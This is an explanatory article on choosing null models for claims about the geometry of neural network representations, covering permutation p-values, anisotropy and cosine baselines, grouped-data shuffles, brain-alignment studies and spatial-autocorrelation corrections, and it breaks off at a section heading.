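# Choosing null models for claims about the geometry of neural representations

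## What does it mean for a geometric pattern to beat chance?

A null model is a procedure for generating artificial data that lacks a claimed effect. Researchers run the same analysis on the artificial and real data, and they accept a pattern only if it is clearly stronger in the real data. In neural network research, null models are used to test geometric claims, such as that certain vectors inside a network lie on a circle, or that two networks arrange the same words in the same way. Whether a claim passes can depend on the null model, because "chance" may mean pure noise or artificial vectors that share nearly every property of the real ones except the one being tested.

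### From text to vectors

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. A vector of $d$ numbers marks a point in a space with $d$ axes, and $d$ is typically in the hundreds or thousands. A stack of layers then modifies the vectors. Within a layer, a component called attention moves information between token positions, and a second component, the multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. Every layer adds its result to the vector it received, a step that *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) writes as

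$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{block}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. Researchers call $h_\ell$ an activation vector. If they feed in a thousand sentences and record one activation vector for each, they have a cloud of a thousand points, and the geometry of a representation is the geometry of that cloud.

To predict the next token, the model scores every token in its vocabulary. It stores another vector for each token, the unembedding vector, and these vectors form the rows of the unembedding matrix. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the last activation vector (after a rescaling). The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the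 example of a sentence about pouring milk into something, where "cup" and "glass" are both likely. Raising both logits equally doesn't affect the choice between them, but a small change in their difference can reverse it. That difference equals the dot product of the activation vector with a single vector, the unembedding vector of "cup" minus that of "glass". The angle between the activation and this difference vector therefore affects which word the model predicts.

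### What counts as a geometry claim

A geometry claim is about the angles between activation vectors, the distances between them, or the space they fill. Many of these claims concern a direction that represents a concept. As *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes it, the usual estimate of this direction is the mean activation over examples that exhibit the concept minus the mean over examples that do not. The working assumption is that moving an activation along this vector strengthens the concept. Researchers can also compute the cosine of the angle between two concept directions, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they point the same way.

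Several directions span a subspace, as two arrows span a plane, and two subspaces can overlap to different degrees. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, examined the leading axes along which a language model's next-word probabilities shift. For models from different families, the subspaces spanned by the top six axes had an overlap of 0.698, where 1 means they are identical.

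Other claims are about shape. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vectors for the calendar months form a circle and those for historical years form a smooth one-dimensional curve.

A dimension estimate is meant to measure how many independent ways the points can vary. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, sampled 2,000 words from GloVe, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, here of 300 numbers. The estimator, which uses how fast distances grow from a word's nearest neighbour out to its twentieth, returned 25.9. The same estimator returned only about 61 on artificial vectors that fill all 300 dimensions, so the 25.9 means little without a comparison and doesn't show that the words lie on a 26-dimensional surface.

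Finally, a claim may concern the similarity between two models. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, fed matching inputs to two networks and measured, among other things, what fraction of each input's $k$ nearest neighbours the networks share. For unrelated networks, the expected fraction is $k/(n-1)$ with $n$ inputs, or about 0.01 with 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs. For some other similarity measures, the score expected by chance is much further from zero and rises with the number of dimensions.

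### The parts of a test

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the statement that the claimed effect is absent. The null model generates artificial datasets, called surrogates, for which that statement is true. The test statistic is the number that measures the pattern, such as a cosine or a dimension estimate. The researcher computes it on the real data and on every surrogate, with the same code and settings, and then looks at where the real value falls relative to the surrogate values.

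Gröger and colleagues, for example, test the null hypothesis that two sets of vectors have no relationship to each other. To make a surrogate, they keep one network's vectors in order and shuffle the other's, so the vector for a photograph of a dog might be paired with the vector for a caption about a bridge. Shuffling changes only the pairing and preserves the geometry within each set.

Shuffling is valid when the items are exchangeable, meaning that if the null hypothesis is true, reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, so the true pairing looks like any other shuffle. This condition fails if, for example, the inputs are sentences taken ten at a time from the same documents. Sentences from one document resemble each other and a free shuffle scatters them, so the real ordering stands out for a reason unrelated to the claim. For grouped data, Gröger and colleagues therefore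 call for restricted permutations, which keep the groups intact.

The false positive rate is the share of tests that report an effect when none exists. A researcher who tests at the 5% level means to keep this rate at or below 5%, and the standard tool for doing so is the permutation p-value. With $K$ surrogates, of which $b$ have a test statistic at least as extreme as the real one,

$$p = \frac{1 + b}{K + 1}.$$

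The two added ones come from counting the real value as one of the draws. If the null hypothesis is true, the real value comes from the same distribution as the $K$ surrogate values, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the $K+1$ draws. The chance that it ranks first is $1/(K+1)$, the chance that it ranks first or second is $2/(K+1)$, and so on.

The number of surrogates therefore limits how small the p-value can be. With ten surrogates, it cannot fall below 1/11, or about 0.09, however extreme the real data are, so the test can never reach the 5% level. Nineteen surrogates are just enough to reach it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that such tests can require little computation, and points out that the minimum is 0.048 with 20 surrogates and 0.0099 with 100.

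Many analysts report $b/K$ instead of $(b+1)/(K+1)$. It looks like the natural estimate, but it can be exactly zero. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that using it raises the false positive rate. With 20 surrogates and a 5% threshold, $b/K$ is significant whenever $b$ is 0 or 1, which under the null hypothesis happens 2 times in 21, nearly double the intended rate. The problem is worse across many tests. In their example from genetics, a researcher runs 1,000 permutations for each of 30,000 genes, none of which has any real effect. About 30 genes still get a p-value of zero, and no correction for multiple testing can remove a zero. Someone who screens thousands of directions in a network has the same problem.

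The formula with the ones is exact if the shuffles all differ from one another and from the original order. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) states this precisely. Most software draws shuffles independently and may repeat some. The exact p-value is then slightly smaller than the formula gives, so the formula is slightly conservative.

### How surprising and how large

A p-value measures how rarely the null model produces a result like the real one. It does not measure how big the effect is. For that there is the raw excess, the real value minus the average over surrogates, in the statistic's own units. Between the two stands the standardized excess, which divides the raw excess by the standard deviation of the surrogate values:

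$$z = \frac{T_{\text{real}} - \text{mean}(T_{\text{surrogate}})}{\text{sd}(T_{\text{surrogate}})}.$$

The raw excess, standardized excess and p-value can give very different impressions of the GloVe estimate. The real value was 25.9 and the surrogates averaged 60.6, a raw excess of −34.7 dimensions and a standardized excess of −118. Quigley used ten surrogates, so the p-value could not be lower than 0.09, however far the real value lay from them. The standardized excess does grow with that distance, but it depends on a standard deviation estimated from ten numbers, and converting it to a probability requires an assumption about the shape of the tails. Quigley uses a standardized excess of 3 as the threshold and calls that a convention. This may be too lenient, because drawing a fresh sample of words from the same embedding moved two of the statistics by about three null standard deviations.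 Allowing for that, Quigley estimates that a result needs an excess of about 7.

A standardized excess can be large even when the effect is small, because it is the raw excess divided by the spread of the surrogates' values. A second dimension estimator in the same work measures distance along a graph that links neighbouring words. On that measure, GloVe fell 44.5 dimensions below its surrogates, and Word2Vec, another older method with fixed word vectors, fell 55.4 below. Yet the standardized excess was −85 for GloVe and only −57 for Word2Vec, because Word2Vec's surrogates varied more. For most statistics, the spread shrinks as the sample grows, so with enough data a trivial raw excess can pass any threshold.

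### Properties a null model can keep

Much of the disagreement between null models is due to covariance. For a cloud of $d$-dimensional vectors, the covariance of coordinates $i$ and $j$ is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the two tend to be high together. These covariances form a $d \times d$ matrix. Its eigenvectors are the perpendicular axes along which the cloud is stretched, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the variances along those axes.

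Real representations are usually anisotropic, meaning they are stretched more in some directions than in others, and their vectors often share a mean direction. This shared direction alone can distort comparisons. When Picozzi compared the unembedding vectors of several language models using raw cosines, one model's geometry appeared to run opposite to that of every other model. Subtracting the mean vector raised the agreement between model families from 0.498 to 0.885.

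The participation ratio condenses the eigenvalues into an effective number of dimensions:

$$P = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

If the variance is equal along all $d$ axes, the participation ratio $P$ is $d$. If all the variance lies along one axis, $P = 1$. Eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 give $P = 36/18 = 2$. For the GloVe sample, Quigley found a participation ratio of 124, while the neighbour-based estimate was 25.9. These numbers are compatible because the participation ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread across axes, while the neighbour-based estimate measures how many dimensions the data have locally. For example, points spaced evenly around a flat circle have a participation ratio of 2 because the circle extends equally along two axes, but a neighbour-based estimate would be close to 1 because a small section of the circle is nearly a straight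 line.

An isotropic null draws vectors with equal variance in every direction. It keeps none of this structure, so its surrogates are often too uniform to be a fair comparison. A covariance-matched null draws Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. The figure of 60.6 for GloVe comes from this kind of null.

### One value against two nulls

Picozzi compared the overlap of 0.698 between six-dimensional subspaces with two nulls, which makes it a good test of what "above chance" means. Along each axis, some words' probabilities shift a great deal and others' hardly at all. Each word therefore has a magnitude (how much its probability moves) and a direction (how that movement divides among the axes).

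The first null shuffles the words, which destroys both magnitudes and directions. The average overlap falls to 0.025, so the real value looks far above chance. The second null keeps each word's magnitude and randomizes only the direction. The average overlap is then 0.636, and the real value exceeds it by 0.063, about 9% of the raw overlap.

| | Shuffled words | Matched magnitudes |
|---|---|---|
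| Real overlap | 0.698 | 0.698 |
| Average overlap under the null | 0.025 | 0.636 |
| Share of the real overlap left over | about 96% | about 9% |

Both comparisons are correct. The first shows that the two models' axes involve the same words, which is unsurprising for models that assign similar probabilities. The second shows that the axes also agree beyond this. The excess is small but statistically secure, with a 95% interval from 0.056 to 0.070. A reader who saw only the first comparison would think that shared directions explained nearly all of the overlap.

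Rejecting a null shows only that the data differ from that null. Suppose a researcher compares the vectors for the twelve months with random vectors, and the test rejects the null. The months may differ from random vectors because they lie on a circle. They may also differ because calendar words sit close together and vary along few axes, in which case months clustered this way without forming a circle would also have led to a rejection. To support the claim of a circle, the test needs a null that includes such non-circular clusters.

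*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that "different nulls answer different questions". In one of its experiments, simple linear classifiers read the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, a widely used language model. The classifiers did far better than random guessing at every layer, but their performance was not statistically distinguishable at any layer from that of classifiers trained on the activations of 100 copies of BERT with randomized weights. The experiment therefore showed that sentiment could be read from BERT's activations, but gave no evidence that this was due to BERT's training.

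The null should also fit the statistic. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses two nulls on the same activations. For its measure of how well a linear classifier can separate two sets of conditions, the null shuffles the class labels and leaves the vectors unchanged. For measures of whether a distinction learned in some conditions carries over to the rest, the null shuffles the coordinates separately within each of eight conditions. This preserves the distances among vectors in the same condition but breaks the alignment between conditions.

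Failing to reject a null supports an even weaker conclusion than rejecting it. For the covariance-matched null, Quigley claims only that a statistic within the null's range can't be distinguished from a consequence of the covariance, given those data and the power of that test. A larger sample or a more sensitive statistic might still separate the two.

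## Why do random vectors and shuffled labels exaggerate significance?

Random vectors and shuffled labels are the easiest null models to build. A researcher who finds a cosine of 0.2 between two concept directions can compare it with the cosines between random vectors. Another who finds that two classes of sentences have different activations can shuffle the class labels and measure the difference again. Both methods tend to produce a narrower null distribution than real activations without the claimed effect would, so an ordinary value looks extreme.

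### Cosines between unrelated vectors

Suppose two vectors come independently from an isotropic distribution in $d$ dimensions. Scaling both vectors to length 1 and rotating the space so that the first lies along the first axis doesn't change the cosine between them. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so the average squared cosine is $1/d$. The average cosine is zero, so the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives the full distribution. The density at a cosine of $z$ is proportional to $(1-z^2)^{(d-3)/2}$, which is very close to a normal curve when $d$ is large.

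Many language models have $d = 4096$, where the cosine between two random isotropic vectors has a standard deviation of $1/64$, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 is 12.8 standard deviations from zero, and the probability that two such vectors reach it is less than $10^{-36}$.

Now let the vectors have mean zero and covariance matrix $S$, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. The average squared length of a vector is the trace of $S$ (the sum of its diagonal entries), which equals $\sum_i \lambda_i$. For two independent vectors $x$ and $y$, the average squared dot product is

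$$E[(x \cdot y)^2] = E[x^\top (y y^\top) x] = E[x^\top S x] = \mathrm{tr}(S^2) = \sum_i \lambda_i^2.$$

Dividing by the average squared lengths of both vectors gives

$$E[\cos^2] \approx \frac{\mathrm{tr}(S^2)}{\mathrm{tr}(S)^2} = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2} = \frac{1}{P},$$

where $P$ is the participation ratio. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) writes the participation ratio in just this form, with the average squared dot product of two independent draws in the denominator.

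The standard deviation of the cosine is therefore about $1/\sqrt{P}$. If $P$ is 40, the standard deviation is 0.158, so a cosine of 0.2 is 1.3 standard deviations from zero. Two unrelated vectors would have a cosine at least that far from zero about a fifth of the time. The isotropic null overstated the number of standard deviations by a factor of $\sqrt{d/P}$, which is about 10 here.

The formula also applies to concept directions computed as the difference between two averages. If a researcher splits examples at random into groups of $n_1$ and $n_2$, the difference between the group averages has covariance $S(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)$. Every eigenvalue shrinks by the same factor, so the participation ratio stays the same. Averaging over more examples therefore shortens these meaningless difference vectors without narrowing the spread of their angles.

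*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (2024) found that cosine similarities between real word vectors had the predicted variance of $1/d$ after whitening, which makes the vectors' variance equal in every direction. Without whitening, the paper predicts that the cosine similarities will vary more, and it suggests using the inverse of their variance as an effective number of dimensions.

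### The effect of a shared mean

Suppose each vector is the sum of a common vector $m$ and its own deviation. The dot product of two unrelated vectors then averages $|m|^2$, and their squared lengths average $|m|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(S)$. Their cosines centre on roughly

$$\frac{|m|^2}{|m|^2 + \mathrm{tr}(S)}$$

and not on zero. If the common vector supplies three quarters of the average squared length, two unrelated vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.75.

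The mean-norm ratio in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) is a simple way to detect this. It divides the length of the average vector by the average length of the vectors. When the vectors have similar lengths, the square of this ratio is close to the average cosine between pairs of vectors, so a ratio of 0.87 corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.75.

Subtracting the mean from every vector corrects the centre of the null distribution but not its width. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that centring makes data look perfectly isotropic by the average-cosine measure without changing how the variance is distributed, so an average cosine near zero is poor evidence of isotropy. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), concept vectors from Google's Gemma3-27B had an average pairwise cosine of only 0.032, but the standard deviation was 0.281. The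 isotropic null predicts a standard deviation of 0.014 for vectors with 5,376 coordinates, as these have. The observed spread is about 20 times wider and corresponds to roughly 13 effective dimensions. Some of it must come from real relationships between the concepts, since many belong to the same semantic categories. Even so, a cosine of 0.2 would be unremarkable in this set, though almost impossible under the isotropic null.

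### Where the approximation fails

The derivation replaces the average of a ratio with a ratio of averages, which causes little error if the vectors have similar lengths. For Gaussian vectors with participation ratio $P$, the standard deviation of the squared length is $\sqrt{2/P}$ times its mean, which is 22% of the mean for $P = 40$ but 100% for $P = 2$. For vectors from any distribution, the mean squared cosine between independent draws is exactly $\mathrm{tr}(M^2)$, where $M$ is the average of $u u^\top$ over the vectors $u$ after each is scaled to length 1.

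Even an exact standard deviation does not determine the tail probabilities of the cosines. If one axis accounts for most of the variance, the cosines cluster near 1 and −1, and a normal curve gives the wrong probabilities. In that case, simulating vectors with the right covariance is safer than using the formula.

The participation ratio is itself estimated from a finite sample. With $n$ vectors, at most $n-1$ eigenvalues of the sample covariance can be nonzero. A sample of 240 isotropic vectors in 4,096 dimensions would have a participation ratio of about 227, when the true value is 4,096. This underestimate makes the null too wide and the test too conservative.

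### How anisotropic real representations are

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied four language models whose representations have 768 coordinates. A cosine is a sum of one term per coordinate, $u_i v_i / (|u||v|)$, so they could measure how much each coordinate contributed to the average cosine between random tokens. One to five coordinates often dominated that average. In two late layers of XLNet, a single coordinate supplied at least 99% of it. That coordinate had a mean of 180 in the final layer, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77.

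A coordinate with a large constant value would raise every cosine equally without changing their ranking, so Timkey and van Schijndel also checked which coordinates made cosines differ between pairs. When they deleted the top coordinate from XLNet's final layer, the recomputed cosines explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original ones, compared with 99.8% for Word2Vec. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were not the ones that mattered most for the models' predictions, so in these layers the cosine mostly measured something the models used little.

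Newer models are also strongly anisotropic. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined 21 models from five families on text in ten languages. At the layer where each model's languages overlapped most, the average cosine similarity between random activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

Two of their models show why a shared mean and unequal variance need separate checks. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both had an average cosine of 0.99. In OPT-6.7B, it took 3,477 of 4,096 axes to capture 98% of the variance around the mean, so the problem was mostly the shared mean. In Qwen3-8B, two axes captured that much. Vectors distributed this way have a participation ratio of at most about 2.1, and their cosines still have a standard deviation of roughly 0.7 after centring.

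The participation ratio also depends on the token at which researchers measure it. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured it over 240 texts at the end of the user's request and at the control token just before the model's reply. The standardized values below follow from the $1/\sqrt{P}$ formula.

| Model | $P$ at the end of the request | Cosine of 0.2, in standard deviations | $P$ at the control token | Cosine of 0.2, in standard deviations |
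|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 62.8 | 1.6 | 14.7 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 | 1.3 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 | 2.0 | 10.2 | 0.6 |

Correlations between coordinates account for most of the narrowness at the control token. When Reblitz-Richardson shuffled each coordinate separately across texts, which preserves each coordinate's variance but destroys the correlations, the participation ratio rose more than tenfold. In another set of activations, the narrowness came from individual coordinates with very large variance. The participation ratio was 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 for Llama-3.1-8B, and it rose to 39 and 89 once every coordinate had the same variance. Such massive activations can also invalidate stricter nulls.

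Neighbouring layers can differ sharply too. Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026), in *Isotropy Cliffs*, gave five models multiple-choice questions and tracked how evenly the variance of the activations was spread. Evenness peaked in the middle or later layers and then dropped abruptly, for instance between layers 23 and 24 of Qwen3-8B. At the same step, the activations clustered by answer. A chance level computed at one layer may therefore be wrong for the next.

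Anisotropy also occurs outside transformers, the attention-based design of most language models. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.9999 between internal states of Mamba-130M, which has no attention. Training against anisotropy doesn't necessarily remove it. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) found a low participation ratio in image models trained with a penalty meant to make their features isotropic.

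### Isotropic thresholds in current work

Researchers still use $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the standard deviation when judging cosines. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) notes that a cosine above 0.05 exceeds three standard deviations. With a participation ratio of 40, a cosine of 0.05 would be only 0.3 standard deviations. The paper's main alignments are much larger, with cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 among three vectors from Gemma-3 12B. These would be 3.1 to 5.2 standard deviations with a participation ratio of 40, but only 1.5 to 2.6 with a participation ratio of 10. The strongest results might well remain significant under a better null, but 0.05 would be too low a threshold.

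*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) divides its cosines by the same isotropic standard deviation, although it also reports that random text activations in the middle layers of one of its models have an average cosine of 0.75. This high average is less of a problem than it seems, because a steering vector is a difference between activations, so their shared mean largely cancels. But unequal variance across directions does not cancel, and the isotropic standard deviation ignores it.

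One remedy is to compare a cosine with cosines between real vectors. *Sanity Checks for Attention Surgery* (2026) measures the cosine between the output of an attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) and the vector the head computes from the current token. It then subtracts the cosine between the same output and the vector for a randomly chosen earlier token. This removes any alignment the output has with earlier tokens in general, but not every effect of anisotropy.

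### Shuffled labels on grouped data

Shuffling labels leaves the vectors unchanged, so it avoids the problems of artificial vectors. *SteerCheck* (2026) tests steering vectors built from pairs of prompts, and one of its nulls randomly swaps the labels within each pair. This null keeps the real activations and the method of building the vector, but it is valid only if the labels within a pair are exchangeable.

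Grouped data often violate exchangeability. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 sentences, 50 from each of 20 templates. Ten templates express one class and ten the other, so every sentence from a template has the same label. The researcher projects each sentence's activation onto a fixed direction, which gives one number per sentence with variance $\sigma^2$. Two numbers from the same template have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5 because the sentences share most of their words, and numbers from different templates are uncorrelated. The class has no effect on the numbers.

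The sum of the $m$ numbers from one template has variance

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho].$$

The bracketed term is the design effect, the factor by which grouping inflates the variance. Here it is $1 + 49 \times 0.5 = 25.5$, so the difference between the class averages varies as much as it would with $1000/25.5$, or about 39, independent sentences. Spatial statisticians make similar corrections for data from neighbouring places.

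A free shuffle hides this because it gives each template about 25 labels of each class, so whatever the template's sentences share nearly cancels out of the difference. The surrogate differences have a standard deviation of about $0.063\sigma$, as if the sentences were independent, while the real difference has a standard deviation of $0.32\sigma$. A test at the 5% level rejects when the real difference is more than 1.96 surrogate standard deviations from zero. That threshold is only 0.39 of the real difference's own standard deviations, so if the difference is normally distributed, the false positive rate is about 70%.

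With 500 sentences per template, the false positive rate rises to about 90%, because the effective sample is still only about 40 but the surrogates vary even less. Even a correlation as weak as 0.05 gives a rate of about 29% with 50 sentences per template.

The solution is to shuffle labels between whole templates. With 20 templates, ten per class, there are 184,756 possible assignments, which is enough for a permutation test. With only six templates, three per class, there are 20, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05.

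If every template instead produces equal numbers of sentences from both classes, the template effects cancel in the real data as well. The design effect is then $1-\rho$, or 0.5. Shuffling labels freely across templates makes the test too strict, with a false positive rate of about 0.6%, so the researcher should shuffle labels within each template.

The shuffled items can also be whole models. Holmström and colleagues asked whether measures of shared structure between languages predict how well a model trained on a task in English does it in other languages. One measure was the average correlation between a neuron's responses to the same sentences in two languages. Across the 21 models, it had a rank correlation of 0.84 with performance, and shuffling scores freely across models gave a p-value below 0.001. But models from the same family share architecture and training data, and when the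 researchers shuffled scores only within families, the p-value was 0.40. A measure based on whether a token's nearest neighbours include other languages remained significant under this restricted shuffle, with a p-value of 0.014. The neuron measure's failure shows that its original result depended on contrasts between families, of which there were only five. The measure may still be useful, because the restricted shuffle discards all differences between families and has little power with so few models.

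### Shuffled splits in comparisons with the brain

Dependence between neighbouring samples has also inflated published results comparing language models with brains. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) recorded the activations of 43 models on texts that people had read or heard during brain recordings. They fitted linear regressions from activations to brain responses and scored the predictions on held-out samples. GPT2-XL predicted brain responses best, and models that were better at predicting the next word tended to predict brain responses better.

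They chose the test samples at random, so sentences from one passage could appear in both the training and test data. Brain responses close together in time resemble each other for reasons that have little to do with language. A regression can therefore score well just by receiving similar inputs for neighbouring sentences.

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a baseline that contains no linguistic information. The baseline assigns similar vectors to neighbouring sentences in a passage and perpendicular vectors to sentences from different passages. With shuffled train-test splits, it outperformed GPT2-XL on the passage-reading data.

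In a larger analysis, *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT2-XL did not do significantly better than the baseline on any of three datasets when the splits were shuffled. The baseline accounted for over 80%, over 50% and nearly 100% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained. When whole passages, sentences or stories were held out instead, the baseline's score fell to zero, as it must by construction. GPT2-XL's score also fell but stayed significantly above zero.

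Shuffled splits also changed which models and layers looked best. On the passage data, GPT2-XL's early and late layers scored highest with shuffled splits, and its middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. Among models that represent words in context, the link between how well a model predicts the next word and how well it predicts brain activity was no longer significant with contiguous splits.

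These findings concern three datasets. In *Open reviews* (2025), the neuroscientist Nastase agreed that the shuffled splits were a mistake, but warned against extending the criticism to the whole field. Other groups had found the link with next-word prediction in much larger samples, and many had used contiguous splits. Hadidi and colleagues found shuffled splits in only one of 28 studies that used other datasets. But *LITcoder* (2025) obtained substantially higher scores with shuffled splits on two other collections of brain scans, so the underlying problem is not limited to the original data.

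Contiguous splits may not be enough. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) compared language models with controls that included time-shifted features and random features with matched autocorrelation. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a simple baseline, but none also beat the best control. Beating the best control is a demanding standard, because the best of several noisy controls will score well partly by luck.

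### What a valid label shuffle tests

If the items are exchangeable, a label shuffle tests for any association between labels and vectors that the statistic can detect. That association may come from sentence length, word frequency or position in a text instead of the concept the labels are meant to represent.

In brain comparisons, for example, networks with random, untrained weights predicted brain responses surprisingly well, which some researchers took as a sign that the transformer design itself is brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues traced the result on the passage data to sentence length and position. In an untrained GPT2-XL, a component of the first layer turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average, so the sum of a sentence's token vectors increases with the number of tokens. With contiguous splits, Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted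 for over 98% of the variance explained by the untrained network in each dataset. The association between the untrained networks and brain responses was real, but it did not support the claim that the transformer design is brain-like.

Word frequency can mislead in the same way. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) tracked token vectors through the later stages of training. In the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the vectors of frequent tokens moved less around their average position, with a correlation of about −0.5 between the logarithm of frequency and distance. Earlier work had found that frequent tokens also have shorter vectors. If one class contains everyday words and the other contains technical terms, their vectors may differ because of frequency alone, and a label shuffle will correctly detect that difference. Shuffling labels only among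 words of similar frequency and length can guard against this.

Label shuffles provide particularly weak evidence for a shape. Suppose the test statistic measures how closely the vectors for the twelve months fit a circle, without using the months' names. Shuffling the names doesn't move the points, so every surrogate has the same value as the real data and the p-value is 1, even if the circle is perfect.

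A statistic that uses the month names can give a small p-value, but it tests whether the order of the months matches their positions. For example, a researcher might correlate the distances between vectors with how many months apart they are, counting December and January as neighbours. If the twelve months lay evenly spaced on a straight line, the correlation would still be 0.53, which is enough to pass a shuffle test at the 5% level.

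## How do brain mapping and spatial statistics build realistic chance maps?

A brain map assigns a number to each place in the brain, such as the thickness of the cortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) or the activity of a gene. Neuroscientists correlate two maps to find out whether the properties are related. Neighbouring places tend to have similar values, which is called spatial autocorrelation. Shuffling values freely among places therefore causes the same problem as shuffling labels among sentences from shared templates. To avoid this, ecologists, geostatisticians and brain researchers have built null models that keep a map's spatial autocorrelation but randomize its layout.

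### Why unrelated smooth maps correlate

Viladomat, Mazumder and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Significance of Global and Local Correlations under Spatial Autocorrelation*, give the extreme case of two straight lines with randomly chosen slopes. Their correlation is 1 if they slope the same way and −1 if they don't, no matter how many points are measured. Most maps are less smooth than a line, but a map with only a few broad hills and valleys still has few ways to vary, so the hills of two unrelated maps often coincide by chance.

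In one simulation, Viladomat and colleagues drew two independent smooth fields on a grid of 10,201 points and found a correlation of 0.3. The standard test, which treats the points as independent, gave a p-value of essentially zero. But when they drew many more independent pairs of the same kind, 16% had a correlation at least that far from zero.

The same is true of brain maps. In *Generative modeling of brain maps with spatial autocorrelation*, Burt, Helmer and colleagues (2020) made random maps as smooth as a real map of the T1w/T2w ratio, an MRI measure that partly reflects how much myelin the cortex contains. The random maps were unrelated to one another, but the standard test found a significant correlation in 91% of pairs because it treated nearly 30,000 points on the cortex as independent observations.

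### Effective sample size

The older remedy keeps the standard test but corrects the sample size. Suppose two unrelated maps cover $N$ places, and let $\rho_X(i,j)$ be the correlation between the values of map $X$ at places $i$ and $j$. The sample correlation $r$ between the maps then has a variance of about

$$\mathrm{var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \rho_X(i,j)\,\rho_Y(i,j).$$

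If the places are independent, only the $N$ terms with $i=j$ remain and the variance is $1/N$. Smoothness in both maps adds positive terms. Clifford, Richardson and Hemon (1989), in *Assessing the Significance of the Correlation between Two Spatial Processes*, turned this variance into an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would make $r$ equally variable:

$$M = 1 + \frac{1}{\mathrm{var}(r)}.$$

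In a small example, 100 places lie around a ring, and the correlation between places $k$ steps apart is $0.9^k$ in both maps. The products of the two maps' correlations are $0.81^k$. Summed over a given place and all the places on either side of it, they come to $1.81/0.19$, or about 9.5. The variance of the correlation between the maps is $9.5/100 = 0.095$, and the effective sample size is about 11. A correlation of 0.4 would have a p-value of about 0.00004 if the 100 places were independent, but with an effective sample size of 11 the p-value is about 0.2.

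Measuring the same ring at 200 places doesn't reduce the variance. Neighbours are now closer together and have a correlation of $\sqrt{0.9}$, so the sum of products doubles to 19 and the variance is still 0.095. Viladomat and colleagues saw this in simulations. At one level of smoothness, the probability of detecting a true correlation of 0.2 was about 42% with 441 grid points and 41% with 10,201. *Null map performance* (2026), from the documentation of NiSpace, a toolbox for comparing brain maps, puts the effective number of observations in these maps at roughly 10 whether a researcher divides the brain into 70 regions or 400.

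If only one of the ring's maps is smooth, the products are zero for all pairs of different places, and the effective sample size returns to about 100. The inflation therefore requires autocorrelation in both maps. When they are equally smooth, the variance is $1/P$, where $P$ is the participation ratio of the matrix of correlations between places. The same result holds for cosines between anisotropic vectors, with coordinates instead of places.

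In practice nobody knows the true autocorrelations, so Clifford and colleagues group pairs of places by distance and estimate one autocovariance per group for each map. They then multiply the two maps' estimates for each group and add up the products, weighting each by the group's number of pairs. Dutilleul revised the calculation in *Modifying the t-Test for Assessing the Correlation between 2 Spatial Processes* (1993). The idea is still in use in software. SpatialPack's *modified.ttest* reports the effective sample size alongside the p-value, and a newer package, brainspice, applies Dutilleul's derivation to brain maps.

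The method is fast, but its variance formula assumes normally distributed fields and applies only to correlations. A researcher may instead want to test the difference between two brain networks, or the share of variance that a few components capture. Surrogate maps can supply a null distribution for any of these statistics.

### Measuring smoothness

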